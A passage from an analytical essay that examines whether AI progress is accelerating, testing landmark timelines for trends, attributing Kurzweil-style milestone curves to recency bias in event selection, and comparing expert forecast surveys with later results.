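Uneven gaps are a known problem for the Laplace test. Kvaløy and Lindqvist (2019), in *A Class of Tests for Trend in Time Censored Recurrent Event Data*, recount how Lewis and Robinson noticed in 1974 that the test often indicated a trend where none could exist, especially when gaps varied more than the constant-rate model predicts. Lewis and Robinson corrected for this by dividing the statistic by the gaps' coefficient of variation (their standard deviation divided by their mean), which is 1 under the constant-rate model.

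Live Science's gaps are more even than that, at 0.63 with the winters and 0.59 without, perhaps because someone writing a short history tries to cover every period. Because the gaps are more even, the correction raises the statistics to 0.75 and 1.20, which are still below 1.64. The correction relies on an approximation for long series, though, so it is rough with so few gaps.

The end of the window causes a different problem, because people tend to ask whether AI is speeding up just after something impressive has happened, which puts an event at the very end. Adding ChatGPT as an eleventh event and closing the window on its release roughly doubles the statistic, from 0.47 to 0.97. If the window stays open until 2026 with no further events added, the statistic falls to 0.62. Kvaløy and Lindqvist cite a warning that ignoring the time between the last event and the end of observation can cause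 considerable bias. An incomplete stretch at the start does much less harm.

### Weighting events and using longer lists

The Laplace test also counts every event equally, although innovations vary enormously in size. An easy fix is to give the more important ones more weight. The mean then becomes a weighted mean with standard deviation *T* × √(Σ*w*²/12) / Σ*w*, where *w* is each event's weight.

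Somebody has to choose the weights, however, and the result depends on the choice. In Live Science's list without the winters, one could reasonably count AlexNet and the transformer three times each, because AlexNet started the deep-learning boom and the transformer underlies today's leading models. The statistic then rises from 0.71 to 1.53, close to significance. But the Dartmouth workshop launched the field, and backpropagation still trains most AI systems. Tripling those two instead gives −0.18, a very slight slowdown. Uneven weights also waste data, because either choice leaves the eight events with only as much information as six equally weighted ones.

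Economists have run into the same difficulty. According to Silverberg, Alfred Kleinknecht combined several lists of innovations and counted an item more than once if it appeared on more than one list. Silverberg calls this weighting rather arbitrary. He and Verspagen counted each innovation once and used the earliest date given for it. Their rule is consistent, but it treats a minor invention the same as a major one.

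Longer lists help more because they increase the power of the test. In simulations by Bain and colleagues, the test detected an elevenfold rise 66 percent of the time with ten expected events and 89 percent of the time with 20. Detecting a doubling 80 percent of the time would take roughly 155 events. Silverberg reports that economists using long lists of innovations have found significant growth in the rate, between 0.5 and 1 percent a year. Over 72 years, that would multiply the rate by 1.4 to 2, an increase that a test using ten events would usually miss. Epoch AI's tests for a change of pace have more data because they use benchmark scores instead of landmarks.

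As a list gets longer, its entries become less comparable and their dates more disputable. Globaïa's *Artificial Intelligence Timeline*, last updated in April 2026, has 529 entries, far more than enough to detect a doubling. It grades them by significance, with labels such as "minor" and "notable", so users can leave out the small ones. But it also includes tic-tac-toe, the mythical bronze giant Talos, *Frankenstein* and projected future milestones. Its first 25 entries run from about 1300 BC to 1854, and more than 500 cover the years since and the future. Any trend test would overwhelmingly reject a constant rate for this list, but much of the crowding toward the present may reflect recent events being easier to find.

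## How choosing the events creates the pattern

Recency bias is a form of selection bias that makes recent events more likely to be listed than equally important older ones. It could explain the crowding in many long timelines besides Globaïa's. The best known of these is the inventor Ray Kurzweil's chart in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). It covers ten billion years, not just the history of AI, and we know where most of its dates came from.

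### Kurzweil's chart and its dates

Each point on the chart is an event. The horizontal axis shows how long ago it happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic. The points follow a nearly straight line from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet, while the gaps shrink from billions of years to decades. Kurzweil reads this as accelerating change that will lead, around 2045, to what he calls the Singularity. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) compares the Singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past, and says the term doesn't mean that anything becomes infinite.

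Kurzweil printed several versions of the chart. The one called "Canonical Milestones" uses dates that the physicist Theodore Modis compiled. Modis describes his method in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). He gathered 302 events from 15 timelines, including Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar and a list from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer. He sorted the events by age into time buckets that get wider the further back they go. The events bunched into clusters, and the average date of each cluster became one of 28 canonical milestones. Kurzweil dropped the Big Bang, which left 27.

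Modis is frank about the weaknesses of his data. Boyer's list came without dates, so Modis added them, and another list consisted of his own guesses. He says the other 12 lists heavily biased both of these lists. One source was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Only Sagan's calendar gave dates for the whole period. Modis also counts 13 of the timelines as independent in one passage and 12 in another.

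The buckets also get wider further back in time. Two clusters count as separate only if they peak in different buckets, so milestones from 100 million years ago have to be much further apart than milestones from the last century. Some of the regular spacing therefore probably comes from the merging, whatever the original lists contained. Merging also combines events that a contemporary would have considered separate, such as the invention of zero, the fall of Rome and the Muslim conquests, which form a single milestone dated 1,440 years before 2000.

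Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, repeats the exercise for human history alone. He groups 128 events into 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to the arrival of AI, which he dates to 2023. ChatGPT supplied 25 of the events, which Modis checked and edited, and he and a colleague had supplied another 25 for the original study. The domestication of fire is now dated to 700,000 years ago instead of 325,000. On a logarithmic axis, that change moves it only a third of the way from one power of ten to the next, so even very large dating errors barely change the line.

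### The case for a real pattern

Modis accepts that any one timeline reflects its author's knowledge and specialty, so he combines many of them. He reasons that an event must have mattered if an investigator singled it out from so many others. If dates from astronomers, biologists and historians still fall on one line, the line is unlikely to be one person's invention.

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov provides better evidence of agreement. In 2003 he presented a list of turning points that he had compiled without knowing about Modis's. Korotayev compared the two lists in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018) and found that they shared no sources. Of Panov's 30 references, 18 were works by Russian scientists published in Russian, while Modis used only works in English.

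Korotayev had serious doubts about both lists, including the choice of events and their dates. He changed his mind after fitting a curve to each list. As Panov had done, he calculated a rate for each event by dividing one by the number of years to the next event. Then he looked for the curve that best fitted these rates, including the date at which the curve goes to infinity.

| | Modis's list, as Kurzweil used it | Panov's list |
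|---|---|---|
| Events | 27 | 20 |
| Period | 10 billion years ago to 1995 | 4 billion years ago to 1991 |
| Milestones per year, *x* years before the singularity | 2.054 / *x*^1.003 | 1.886 / *x*^1.01 |
| Singularity | 2029 | 2027 |
| R² | 0.9989 | 0.9991 |

R² is the share of the variation that the curve accounts for, so both fits are almost perfect. Both exponents are so close to 1 that Korotayev drops them, which leaves a simple hyperbola. With a constant of about 2, the rate is one milestone per century around 1829 and one per thousand years around the time of Christ. Each milestone falls halfway between the previous one and 2029. Kurzweil calls the trend exponential, but this hyperbola reaches infinity in 2029, which an exponential curve never does.

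People who accept the pattern still disagree about what it implies. Panov's calculation put the singularity in 2004. Korotayev expects no burst of progress in the late 2020s and interprets the singularity date as a turning point after which change slows. Modis also rejects the singularity, and fits a bell-shaped curve that peaks in the mid-1990s to the amount of change per milestone.

Modis defines a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one, and then treats all the milestones as equally important. A gap half as long therefore means twice as much change. This assumes premise 4 of the argument, that shrinking gaps mean faster improvement, so his chart cannot be used to support that premise.

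### A straight line from a steady history

Suppose that someone compiling a list cares less about events the longer ago they happened. Let *t* be the number of years before the present, and suppose that the list includes *a*/*t* events per year at that distance, where *a* is a constant. The expected number of entries between two dates *t*₁ and *t*₂ is then

∫ (*a*/*t*) d*t* = *a* ln(*t*₂/*t*₁).

Only the ratio of the two dates matters. The list will have as many entries from 10 to 100 years ago as from 1,000 to 10,000 years ago, although the older period is a hundred times as long. The gap between entries near *t* is about one divided by the density, or *t*/*a*. Taking logarithms gives

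log(gap) = log *t* − log *a*.

On Kurzweil's axes, the gap *t*/*a* is a straight line with a slope of 1, and *a* only moves it up or down. If we plot rates instead of gaps, we get *a*/*t*, a hyperbola that goes to infinity at the present. The derivation uses no facts about history except that every period has enough events to choose from. When entries are sparse, *t*/*a* is a rough approximation, but the gap is still a fixed fraction of *t* on average, so the slope doesn't change.

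A hypothetical example shows how effectively the choice of events can create a pattern. A civilisation makes exactly one important discovery every ten years for 10,000 years. The discoveries are all equally important, so its pace never changes. A historian picks ten of the thousand and spreads them over a timeline that has to include both the distant past and the reader's own lifetime.

| Years before the present | Years to the next event on the list | Gap as a share of the time before the present |
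|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 3,000 | 60% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| 500 | 300 | 60% |
| 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 10 | – | – |

On logarithmic axes, these gaps fit a straight line with a slope of 1.00 and an R² of 0.998. The rate is about 1.9/*t*, close to the constants Korotayev found. The historian included about one in three of the discoveries from the last century and one in 300 of those from more than 1,000 years ago. So a history with no acceleration can produce a near-perfect hyperbola.

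Korotayev's high R² is therefore much less impressive than it looks. When dates span nine powers of ten, even a carelessly chosen list of events will fit the line well. If the gaps were typically too long or too short by a factor of 1.6, R² would still be about 0.99.

The real lists look much like the invented one. The next table shows how many of their dates fall in each power of ten, using the midpoint where Panov gives a range.

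| Years before 2000 | Modis's list | Panov's list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 to 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 3 | 2 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 3 | 3 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 3 | 2 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 4 | 3 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 2 | 2 |
| 10 million to 100 million | 3 | 2 |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 3 | 2 |
| 1 billion to 10 billion | 3 | 2 |
| 10 billion | 1 | – |

If events happened at a constant rate and all of them were listed, each full row would have ten times as many events as the one above it. Instead, Modis's list has about three in nearly every row from 100 years ago onwards, and Panov's has two or three. Spreading events evenly along a logarithmic timeline would produce this pattern, but so would a real hyperbola, so we can't tell from the chart which of the two we are looking at.

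ENIAC, Deep Blue and ChatGPT could form a very short list of the same kind. As of October 2026, they date from about 81, 29 and 4 years ago, so each is several times as old as the next.

### The early critics

*Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), a blog post published within months of Kurzweil's book, set out this derivation. It argues that list makers want to cover a very long period and also include something relevant to their readers, so they give less detail the further back they go. Someone living today might list only the Reformation for the 16th century but include radio, television, flight, nuclear weapons, transistors and the internet for the 20th. The post also plots Modis's data on ordinary axes, where a straight line fits with an R² of only 0.7.

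In Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005), Kevin Drum remarked that, according to the line on this chart, the Singularity should already be imminent, not 40 years away. Kurzweil replied by email that extending a line on two logarithmic axes isn't valid. If he is right, the line can't support a forecast either. Kevin Kelly overstated the problem when he wrote in The Technium that any chart of this type shows a singularity at time zero, which is always now. A complete list of the invented civilisation's discoveries would give a flat line at ten years on the same axes, so it takes a selective list as well as logarithmic axes to make the line slope.

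In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Schmidhuber is an unusual critic of such patterns because he had found them himself. His list of computing breakthroughs runs from the first mechanical calculator in 1623 to Babbage's programmable design in the 1830s, the theory and first working machines of 1931 to 1941, and the World Wide Web in 1990. The gaps are roughly 200, 100 and 50 years, and the series converges between 2030 and 2040. To get this result, he has to treat the move from relays to vacuum tubes, transistors and chips as predictable, incremental progress, whereas Modis made the transistor part of a milestone in the history of the universe.

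Schmidhuber warns readers to treat such lists with some skepticism. He was born in 1963 and admits that he would like to live to see the convergence, which may lead him to notice patterns that fit his wishes. He also imagines a historian in 1525 who lists the printing press in about 1444, Columbus's voyage 48 years later, and the Reformation 24 years after that. Assuming that the gaps would keep halving, this historian would have predicted that history would converge around 1540.

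His explanation is that people and societies give the same amount of memory to each successively longer stretch of the past. *Graceful forgetting* (2025), a paper on memory, offers some support, because it says repeated summarising leaves fewer samples of the distant past, which fits a logarithmic timeline. But the paper is about memory in general, and people who compile timelines use reference books. The paper makes recency bias plausible but doesn't show how much of it a particular list contains.

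### Whether agreement between lists answers the objection

Modis raised the objection himself in 2012, conceding that fading memory alone would be enough to explain the exponential pattern of his milestones. A friend had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether Thomas Edison or people a thousand years from now would agree.

By 2025 Modis had replied that a handful of the most important milestones should not be forgotten with time. He says that his forecasts depend mainly on the six most recent milestones, from the Renaissance onwards, and that people are unlikely to have forgotten an event of that rank in so short a period. He also doesn't think we are overlooking recent milestones, because people recognised the importance of the internet and AI instantly.

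The reply addresses the problem of forgetting older events, but not the problem of judging older and recent events by different standards. Although we remember the steam engine, we still need to know whether the internet deserves the same rank, and whether someone in 1800 would have split the 18th century into several milestones instead of one. Instant recognition doesn't help either, because we would also expect it if people overrate recent events.

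Panov's list is a better reply because he and Modis couldn't have copied each other, but they could still share a bias. Each compiled his list around 2000 and ran it from billions of years ago to his own time. Korotayev finds only one milestone, the origin of life, that has roughly the same name and date in both lists. He calls the correlation between the lists really weak for most of the period between 400 million and 150,000 years ago.

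Korotayev finds it striking that such different lists fit the same curve, but it is less striking if the curve reflects how people space out their choices. If both men were detecting the same real turning points, their events should match. Instead, the lists match in the number of events per power of ten. They could be two different samples from the same accelerating history, but they would show its true rate only if an event's chance of being included stayed the same throughout, and whether it did is the point in dispute.

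The closeness of the two singularity dates, 2029 and 2027, adds little evidence. Moving the singularity by 30 years hardly changes its distance from an event 10,000 years ago, so the fitted date depends almost entirely on the last few milestones. It therefore mostly reflects how close to their own time the two authors were willing to place their last entries. In Modis's list, which counts back from 2000, each milestone is between 1.5 and 4 times as old as the next, except that the second-to-last, at 50 years, is ten times as old as the last, at 5 years. Counting from 2029 instead reduces that ratio to 2.3, in line with the others.

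### More people, more inventions

Population growth could also explain the pattern, alongside recency bias. There are far more people than there used to be, and more people can make more discoveries per century. If so, the rise in events per year is real. The blog post on the "special present" gives this as a possible cause of the acceleration over the last two thousand years, and its author suspects it matters more than selection in that period.

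Unlike milestones, population figures don't depend on anyone's idea of what is important. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues showed that world population since the year 1 had followed a hyperbola that would reach infinity in November 2026. Korotayev writes it as 215,000 / (2027 − year), in millions of people. Panov's milestones follow roughly 1.9 / (2027 − year), in milestones per year. Dividing the milestone rate by the population cancels the year, so on these figures the rate per person has stayed constant, at just under one milestone per century per billion people, even though the yearly rate has risen enormously.

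Korotayev's explanation for this is that more people produce more inventions and better technology supports more people, so each speeds up the other. He also reports Alexey Fomin's calculations that population grew by a factor of about 2.8 from each of Panov's revolutions to the next, while the time between revolutions shrank by a similar factor.

That match is weaker evidence than it seems. If population follows a hyperbola, it grows by the same factor each time the years left until about 2027 shrink by the same proportion. Any list of events spaced this way would therefore give Fomin's result, whether the events caused the growth or someone just chose events with that spacing.

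Human population also can't explain milestones that came before humans, such as the first mammals or flowering plants, which fall on the same line as the rest. The simplest explanation for these is how the events were chosen. For the last few thousand years, though, we should expect a population many times larger to have produced more inventions per century. Population growth and the choice of events probably both contribute to the pattern in that period, but we can't tell from the lists how much each contributes.

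If population is the cause, the acceleration should also have weakened by now. World population began to fall behind the hyperbola in the early 1970s. Korotayev takes this as a sign that the rate of milestones has been slowing too, decades before the date when his own curve goes to infinity.

### Huebner's opposite result

Jonathan Huebner's *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), published the same year as Kurzweil's book, reached the opposite conclusion. Huebner divided the number of innovations in a reference chronology by world population and found that innovation per head was declining. Korotayev cites the study as part of a growing body of evidence for a long-term slowdown.

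Huebner divides the number of innovations by world population, so his measure is closer to how productive people are at inventing than to the pace of invention. If the population doubles while innovation per head falls by a quarter, the number of innovations per year still rises by half. Huebner could therefore be right about the decline per head even if milestones are coming faster. World population is also a crude substitute for the number of researchers, which can grow much faster or slower.

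An editor with limited space might give each recent decade in the chronology about the same number of entries, however much happened in it. World population nearly quadrupled between 1900 and 2000, so an even number of entries per decade would make innovation per head appear to fall by almost three-quarters over the century, whatever the true rate. Historians may also need decades to see which recent inventions mattered, which would leave too few entries at the end of the chronology, the opposite effect to recency bias.

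Kurzweil's chart and Huebner's study both use dated events that somebody thought worth recording, but they support opposite conclusions. The difference depends on how the events are chosen and whether they are counted per year or per person, and neither choice has much to do with how fast technology was improving.

### How to detect the bias

Comparing AI timelines compiled in different decades can reveal recency bias. If the speed-up is real, a list from 1990 and a list from 2020 should show it in the same years. If it appears only because list makers favor recent events, each list will be crowded just before its own date, and the newer list will have few events from the years that were crowded in the older one.

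The *a*/*t* rule predicts how much the count for a given period falls when the list is made later. A list made in 1990 should have *a* ln(40/10), or about 1.4*a*, entries for the years 1950 to 1980. A list made in 2020 should have *a* ln(70/40), or about 0.56*a*, for the same years, a drop of 60 percent, although nothing about those years has changed. Truly greater achievements could also push older ones off a list of fixed length, so a drop alone wouldn't prove bias. A speed-up that moves with the date of the list would be stronger evidence.

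Live Science's list has no entry between Deep Blue in 1997 and AlexNet in 2012. IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and someone compiling the list that year would probably have included it. One omission proves little, but it would be easy to check several lists for events that later lists omit.

Another check is to apply one fixed rule for inclusion to every period. "Important breakthroughs" does not work as a rule because the standard can drift without anyone noticing. "The first program to beat the reigning world champion at a game" leaves much less room for personal judgment and applies to draughts and Go alike. People can still choose a rule because they like the dates it gives, which is a reason to prefer lists fixed in advance.

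The sharpest test of Kurzweil's chart is to redraw it as of an earlier year, but deleting everything after 1900 from Modis's list doesn't do this. He chose the remaining events from the viewpoint of 2000, so their spacing still points to a date around 2000. The shortened list would therefore seem to confirm that the singularity was already visible in 1900.

The test requires a list compiled around 1900. If Korotayev's equation describes history, milestones around 1890 should be about 70 years apart, which is half the time from 1890 to 2029. If the pattern instead comes from how people choose events, a list written in 1900 should have gaps of only about five years around 1890, which is half the time from 1890 to 1900.

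According to Korotayev, the historian Henry Adams calculated in 1909 that human history would reach a singularity in 1921 or 2025, depending on which version of his method he used. The first date was only 12 years away, as we would expect from recency bias. The second is close to the dates Korotayev found a century later.

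## Milestones written down in advance

A list of milestones fixed in advance removes the hindsight that probably helped to shape Kurzweil's chart, because nobody can pick a milestone for its convenient date before the date is known. The list's author also can't quietly drop the milestones that machines fail to reach.

Milestones written down in advance are still biased towards things people can already imagine. In mid-2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol two months earlier, and eight of the milestones involve games. None of the 32 describes a general assistant like ChatGPT, which came out six years later, though three are about answering factual questions, which is the closest the list gets.

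Near goals are also easier to describe than distant ones. The researchers expected AI to reach 20 of the milestones within ten years, nine in the second decade, none in the third and three after that. If AI had reached every milestone on its forecast date, a chart of those dates would show a steep slowdown after 2026, however fast AI was improving. A list written in advance therefore tends to run out of events, unlike one written afterwards, which tends to have too many recent ones.

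### Chess forecasts with a deadline

In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell published the most famous dated forecast in AI. They predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition", and a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem (quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). They extrapolated from what computers had recently done, such as designing small electric motors and learning the rudiments of chess, and from how fast they saw research moving.

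Deep Blue beat the world champion 39 years after the prediction was published, rather than within ten. The win didn't quite match the prediction's wording, because Kasparov's title wasn't at stake, though the clause about the rules arguably covers this. *ComputerChess History*, written while Kasparov was still ahead of the machines, attributes the failure to the complexity of human thought and the difficulty of modelling it. But Deep Blue won largely through fast search, so a lack of computing speed explains at least as much.

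In 1968, as Simon and Newell's deadline ran out, the Scottish chess player David Levy bet that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. The computer scientist John McCarthy took the other side. Levy won the bet in 1978 by beating Chess 4.7, the strongest program of the time, although he lost one game. Deep Thought beat him 4–0 in 1989, 11 years after McCarthy's deadline.

Chess programs kept getting stronger throughout those decades, as their ratings show. They missed the predicted dates because forecasters had been too optimistic, not because progress had slowed. Likewise, a milestone can come early because forecasters expected too little, even if progress hasn't sped up.

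Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's 2012 study analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that experts and amateurs gave much the same dates. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the two researchers and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found that forecasters habitually place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. If forecasters in every decade say "about 20 years", the predicted date gets a year later every year, and the predictions are of very little use for measuring pace.

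### What researchers expected in 2016

The survey by Grace and her co-authors is more useful because most of its milestones are specific tasks. They invited everyone they could contact who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 people replied, a response rate of 21 percent. They asked a random subset of the respondents about each milestone, sometimes as few as 24 people.

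Some respondents gave the year by which a milestone would have a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of being feasible, while others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 25 or 50 years. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the point where the average reached 50 percent as the median date. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls. The form of the question also matters. Respondents who supplied years gave dates about 29 percent closer for machines that outperform people at every task than those who supplied probabilities, after adjusting for their backgrounds.

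The table compares six of the milestones with the best-known result that might count as reaching each one.

| Milestone | Median date | Nearest result | Early or late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | Early 2020 | Pluribus beat leading professionals in July 2019 | About six months early, read generously |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop worker | Early 2022 | No robot had done so by then | Late |
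| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | Mid-2022 | AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 percent of players in October 2019 | This result doesn't qualify |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | OpenAI released Codex in 2021 | About three years early, read generously |
| Write a school history essay that earns high grades and passes plagiarism detectors | Early 2026 | OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 | About three years early |
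| Do as well as the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 in November 2025 | About 24 years early |

Several of these verdicts depend on the exact wording of the milestone. Pluribus played a long series of six-player hands, not a tournament. AlphaStar was better than almost all StarCraft II players, but the milestone is about the very best. Under the Python milestone, the system gets only a description of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. Codex had far more help than the milestone allows, because it was trained on a huge amount of public code that surely included sorting programs.

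The essay milestone is clearer. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 earned the top grade on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, which includes essays. The plagiarism detectors in the milestone look for copied text, and GPT-4 mostly writes new sentences. The milestone doesn't mention software that tries to recognise AI writing.

DeepSeek tested its own model on the 2024 Putnam problems, on which the best student had scored 90. A stricter reading of the milestone would require the model to take the exam under the same conditions as the students. The better-known results from the International Mathematical Olympiad don't count, because that is a different competition. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42 there in 2024, which is silver-medal standard, and 35 in 2025, which is gold.

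The same paper recalls a forecast that the AI researcher Christian Szegedy based on landmarks alone. In 2020 he argued that because computers had passed humans at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, they should pass humans at proving theorems by 2030. Mathematicians took this for a joke, since he had only two data points, but *Calabi-Yau at 50* now calls his date conservative. The 2016 survey had put a related milestone in 2059: routinely finding and proving theorems good enough for top journals, without human help. Szegedy came closer with a much worse method than surveying experts, but one good forecast doesn't show that extrapolating from two dates is reliable.

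The survey's biggest surprise is also a poor measure of its accuracy. By 2026, a milestone forecast for 2050 may have arrived early, but it can't be late yet. Counting every early arrival therefore makes forecasters look too cautious, even if their errors are evenly balanced. A fairer test would measure the share of milestones AI had reached by mid-2026 among only the 20 due within ten years. If the forecasts were right on average, that share should be somewhat above half.

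### How later surveys moved

Later surveys show how researchers changed their minds. In late 2019 another team surveyed the field for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) and contacted people who had answered in 2016. The team could match 49 of them to their earlier answers, and this group now put several near-term milestones closer. Neither a change in respondents nor a change in wording can explain the shift. These were the same people, and a member of the team explained in a comment on *2022 AI expert survey results* that they got exactly the same questions both times.

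Grace's team received answers from 2,778 researchers for the 2023 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports at least a 50 percent chance that by 2028 AI could, without help, build a payment-processing website from scratch, produce a song indistinguishable from a new one by a popular musician, and download and fine-tune a large language model. The song was already on the 2016 list, with a median date in early 2027, so the two forecasts are consistent. The other two tasks are new. Hardly anyone in 2016 would have thought to ask whether an AI could fine-tune a large language model, and coding agents were doing such work well before 2028.

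Grace's surveys have also always asked about high-level machine intelligence, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Nobody can check those forecasts yet, but the revisions between surveys are large. The latest survey dates from December 2024, but its results only came out in September 2026. The medians below are from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on that survey.

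| Survey | Date with a 50 percent chance | Years away | Change in date since the last survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | – |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 2 years earlier |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 12 years earlier |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 5 years earlier |

The predicted dates moved most between the two surveys on either side of ChatGPT's release, and less than half as much by the following survey. Part of the larger jump could have come from a change in who was surveyed. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers invited authors from two publication venues before 2023 and from six after that. Grace, who has led all four surveys, advises readers to treat the dates as rough estimates.

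The 2024 sample of 1,580 people also probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, as Portfolio notes, because those companies now publish less at the venues Grace's team draws on. The median date was 2042 for automating every task but 2098 for automating every occupation, and the researchers can't fully explain the 56-year difference. The 2042 date was also 18 years away, and forecasters have habitually put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away.

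### Early is not the same as accelerating

*AI Goes Mainstream* is the 2026 report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a panel that assesses the field every five years. Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, lists as one of the report's main findings that the pace of the past five years was unprecedented and that few people predicted where AI would be today. The second claim doesn't support the first, because people can underestimate progress even when its pace is steady, just as a passenger who expects a train to take four hours can arrive in three without the train ever speeding up.

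Suppose a milestone is at distance *D*, AI moves at a steady pace *v*, and forecasters assume a slower pace *u*. They predict a wait of *D*/*u* years, but the real wait is *D*/*v*, so the forecast is too long by a factor of *v*/*u* even though AI's pace never changed. In 2016, researchers predicted a wait of 33.8 years for the Putnam milestone. DeepSeek's result came after about 9.4 years, so the forecast was too long by a factor of 3.6. Progress in AI mathematics may have sped up during those years. But the same factor would result if the pace had always been 3.6 times what researchers assumed, or if the Putnam was much easier for machines than they thought.

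We can learn more from several rounds of forecasts. In the example below, forecasters predict the yearly gain on a test, in points, three years in a row.

| Actual gains | Forecasts | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Steady: 20, 20, 20 | Never revised: 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10 |
| Steady: 20, 20, 20 | Last year's gain: 10, 20, 20 | 10, 0, 0 |
| Rising: 20, 30, 40 | Never revised: 10, 10, 10 | 10, 20, 30 |
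| Rising: 20, 30, 40 | Last year's gain: 10, 20, 30 | 10, 10, 10 |

If the forecasts stay the same and the errors grow, the pace has risen. Errors that stay the same can come from a steady pace and forecasters who never learn, or from a rising pace and forecasters who are always a year behind. To tell these apart, we have to check whether the forecasts went up.

We can measure gains directly on a test with a fixed scale, so forecasts are more useful for milestones that have no common scale. A predicted wait gives a rough estimate of how far away a milestone is, which the argument from shrinking gaps lacks. But to use forecasts this way, we would need the same kinds of people to answer the same kinds of questions over the same length of time in each round. If forecasters became more cautious, their errors would grow even if AI progress were steady.

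### Who was surprised in 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has compared forecasts with results. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* summarises its September 2025 paper. In 2022, both AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, underestimated future progress on three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuaLITY (questions about long texts).

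The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of scientists, industry leaders, economists and forecasters, and it suspects that they still substantially underestimate AI progress. It bases this on their low median forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very difficult programming problems. The panelists disagree widely, however. The top quarter of superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60 percent of those problems by 2030. On whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent or more and another quarter at 30 percent or less.

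A different group did much better on one-year forecasts. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey, open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, in which 421 people predicted where AI would be at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, their median forecasts were basically right on research engineering and advanced mathematics, and fairly close on fixing software bugs and operating a computer. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, they were 20 percentage points too low. Some forecasters seem to have thought about how hard the challenges were instead of extending the existing trend.

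AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that these respondents' median date for human-level machine intelligence was 2030, compared with 2042 in the latest expert survey. They also underestimated the growth in AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. The two comparisons use different benchmarks and cover different lengths of time, and forecasting one year ahead is much easier than forecasting three. Even so, progress in 2025 surprised some forecasters and not others, so surprise alone can't show that the pace rose.

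The one-year survey could still become a test of acceleration, because its organisers are repeating it for 2026. The new forecasts already allow for 2025's progress, so if forecasters who were about right in 2025 turn out to be far too low in 2026, that would be much better evidence of a rising pace than any single early milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* sets up a similar check. In April and May 2026, its panel forecast METR's 80 percent time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI model completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The starting value was 1.5 hours.

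A forecast can also be about the pace itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites one from August 2025, in which experts and superforecasters gave an 8 to 20 percent chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. A tripling of its growth rate would be acceleration by definition, whether or not anyone had predicted it.

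### Whether progress felt faster

Grace and her co-authors also asked researchers in 2016 whether machine learning had progressed faster in the first or the second half of their careers. About two-thirds chose the second half and about a tenth the first. (The paper's text gives 67 and 10 percent, and its supplementary table gives 65 and 11, with 24 percent saying the halves were about equal.)

The median career was six years, so a typical respondent was comparing roughly 2010–2013 with 2013–2016. The field was booming by then, and the answers may well be right about those years. But they aren't evidence of a longer trend, and someone who joined because of the boom had no long slump to compare it with.

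The question also leaves "progress" undefined. On any measure that doubles steadily, the second half of a career contains the larger gains. Researchers also follow more of the field after three years than when they start, so they notice more advances, and recent advances are easier to remember. Any of these could lead a large majority to choose the second half, even in an ordinary period. Asking the same question during a measured slowdown would show whether researchers can tell when progress has slowed.

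## Why landmarks can bunch when progress is steady

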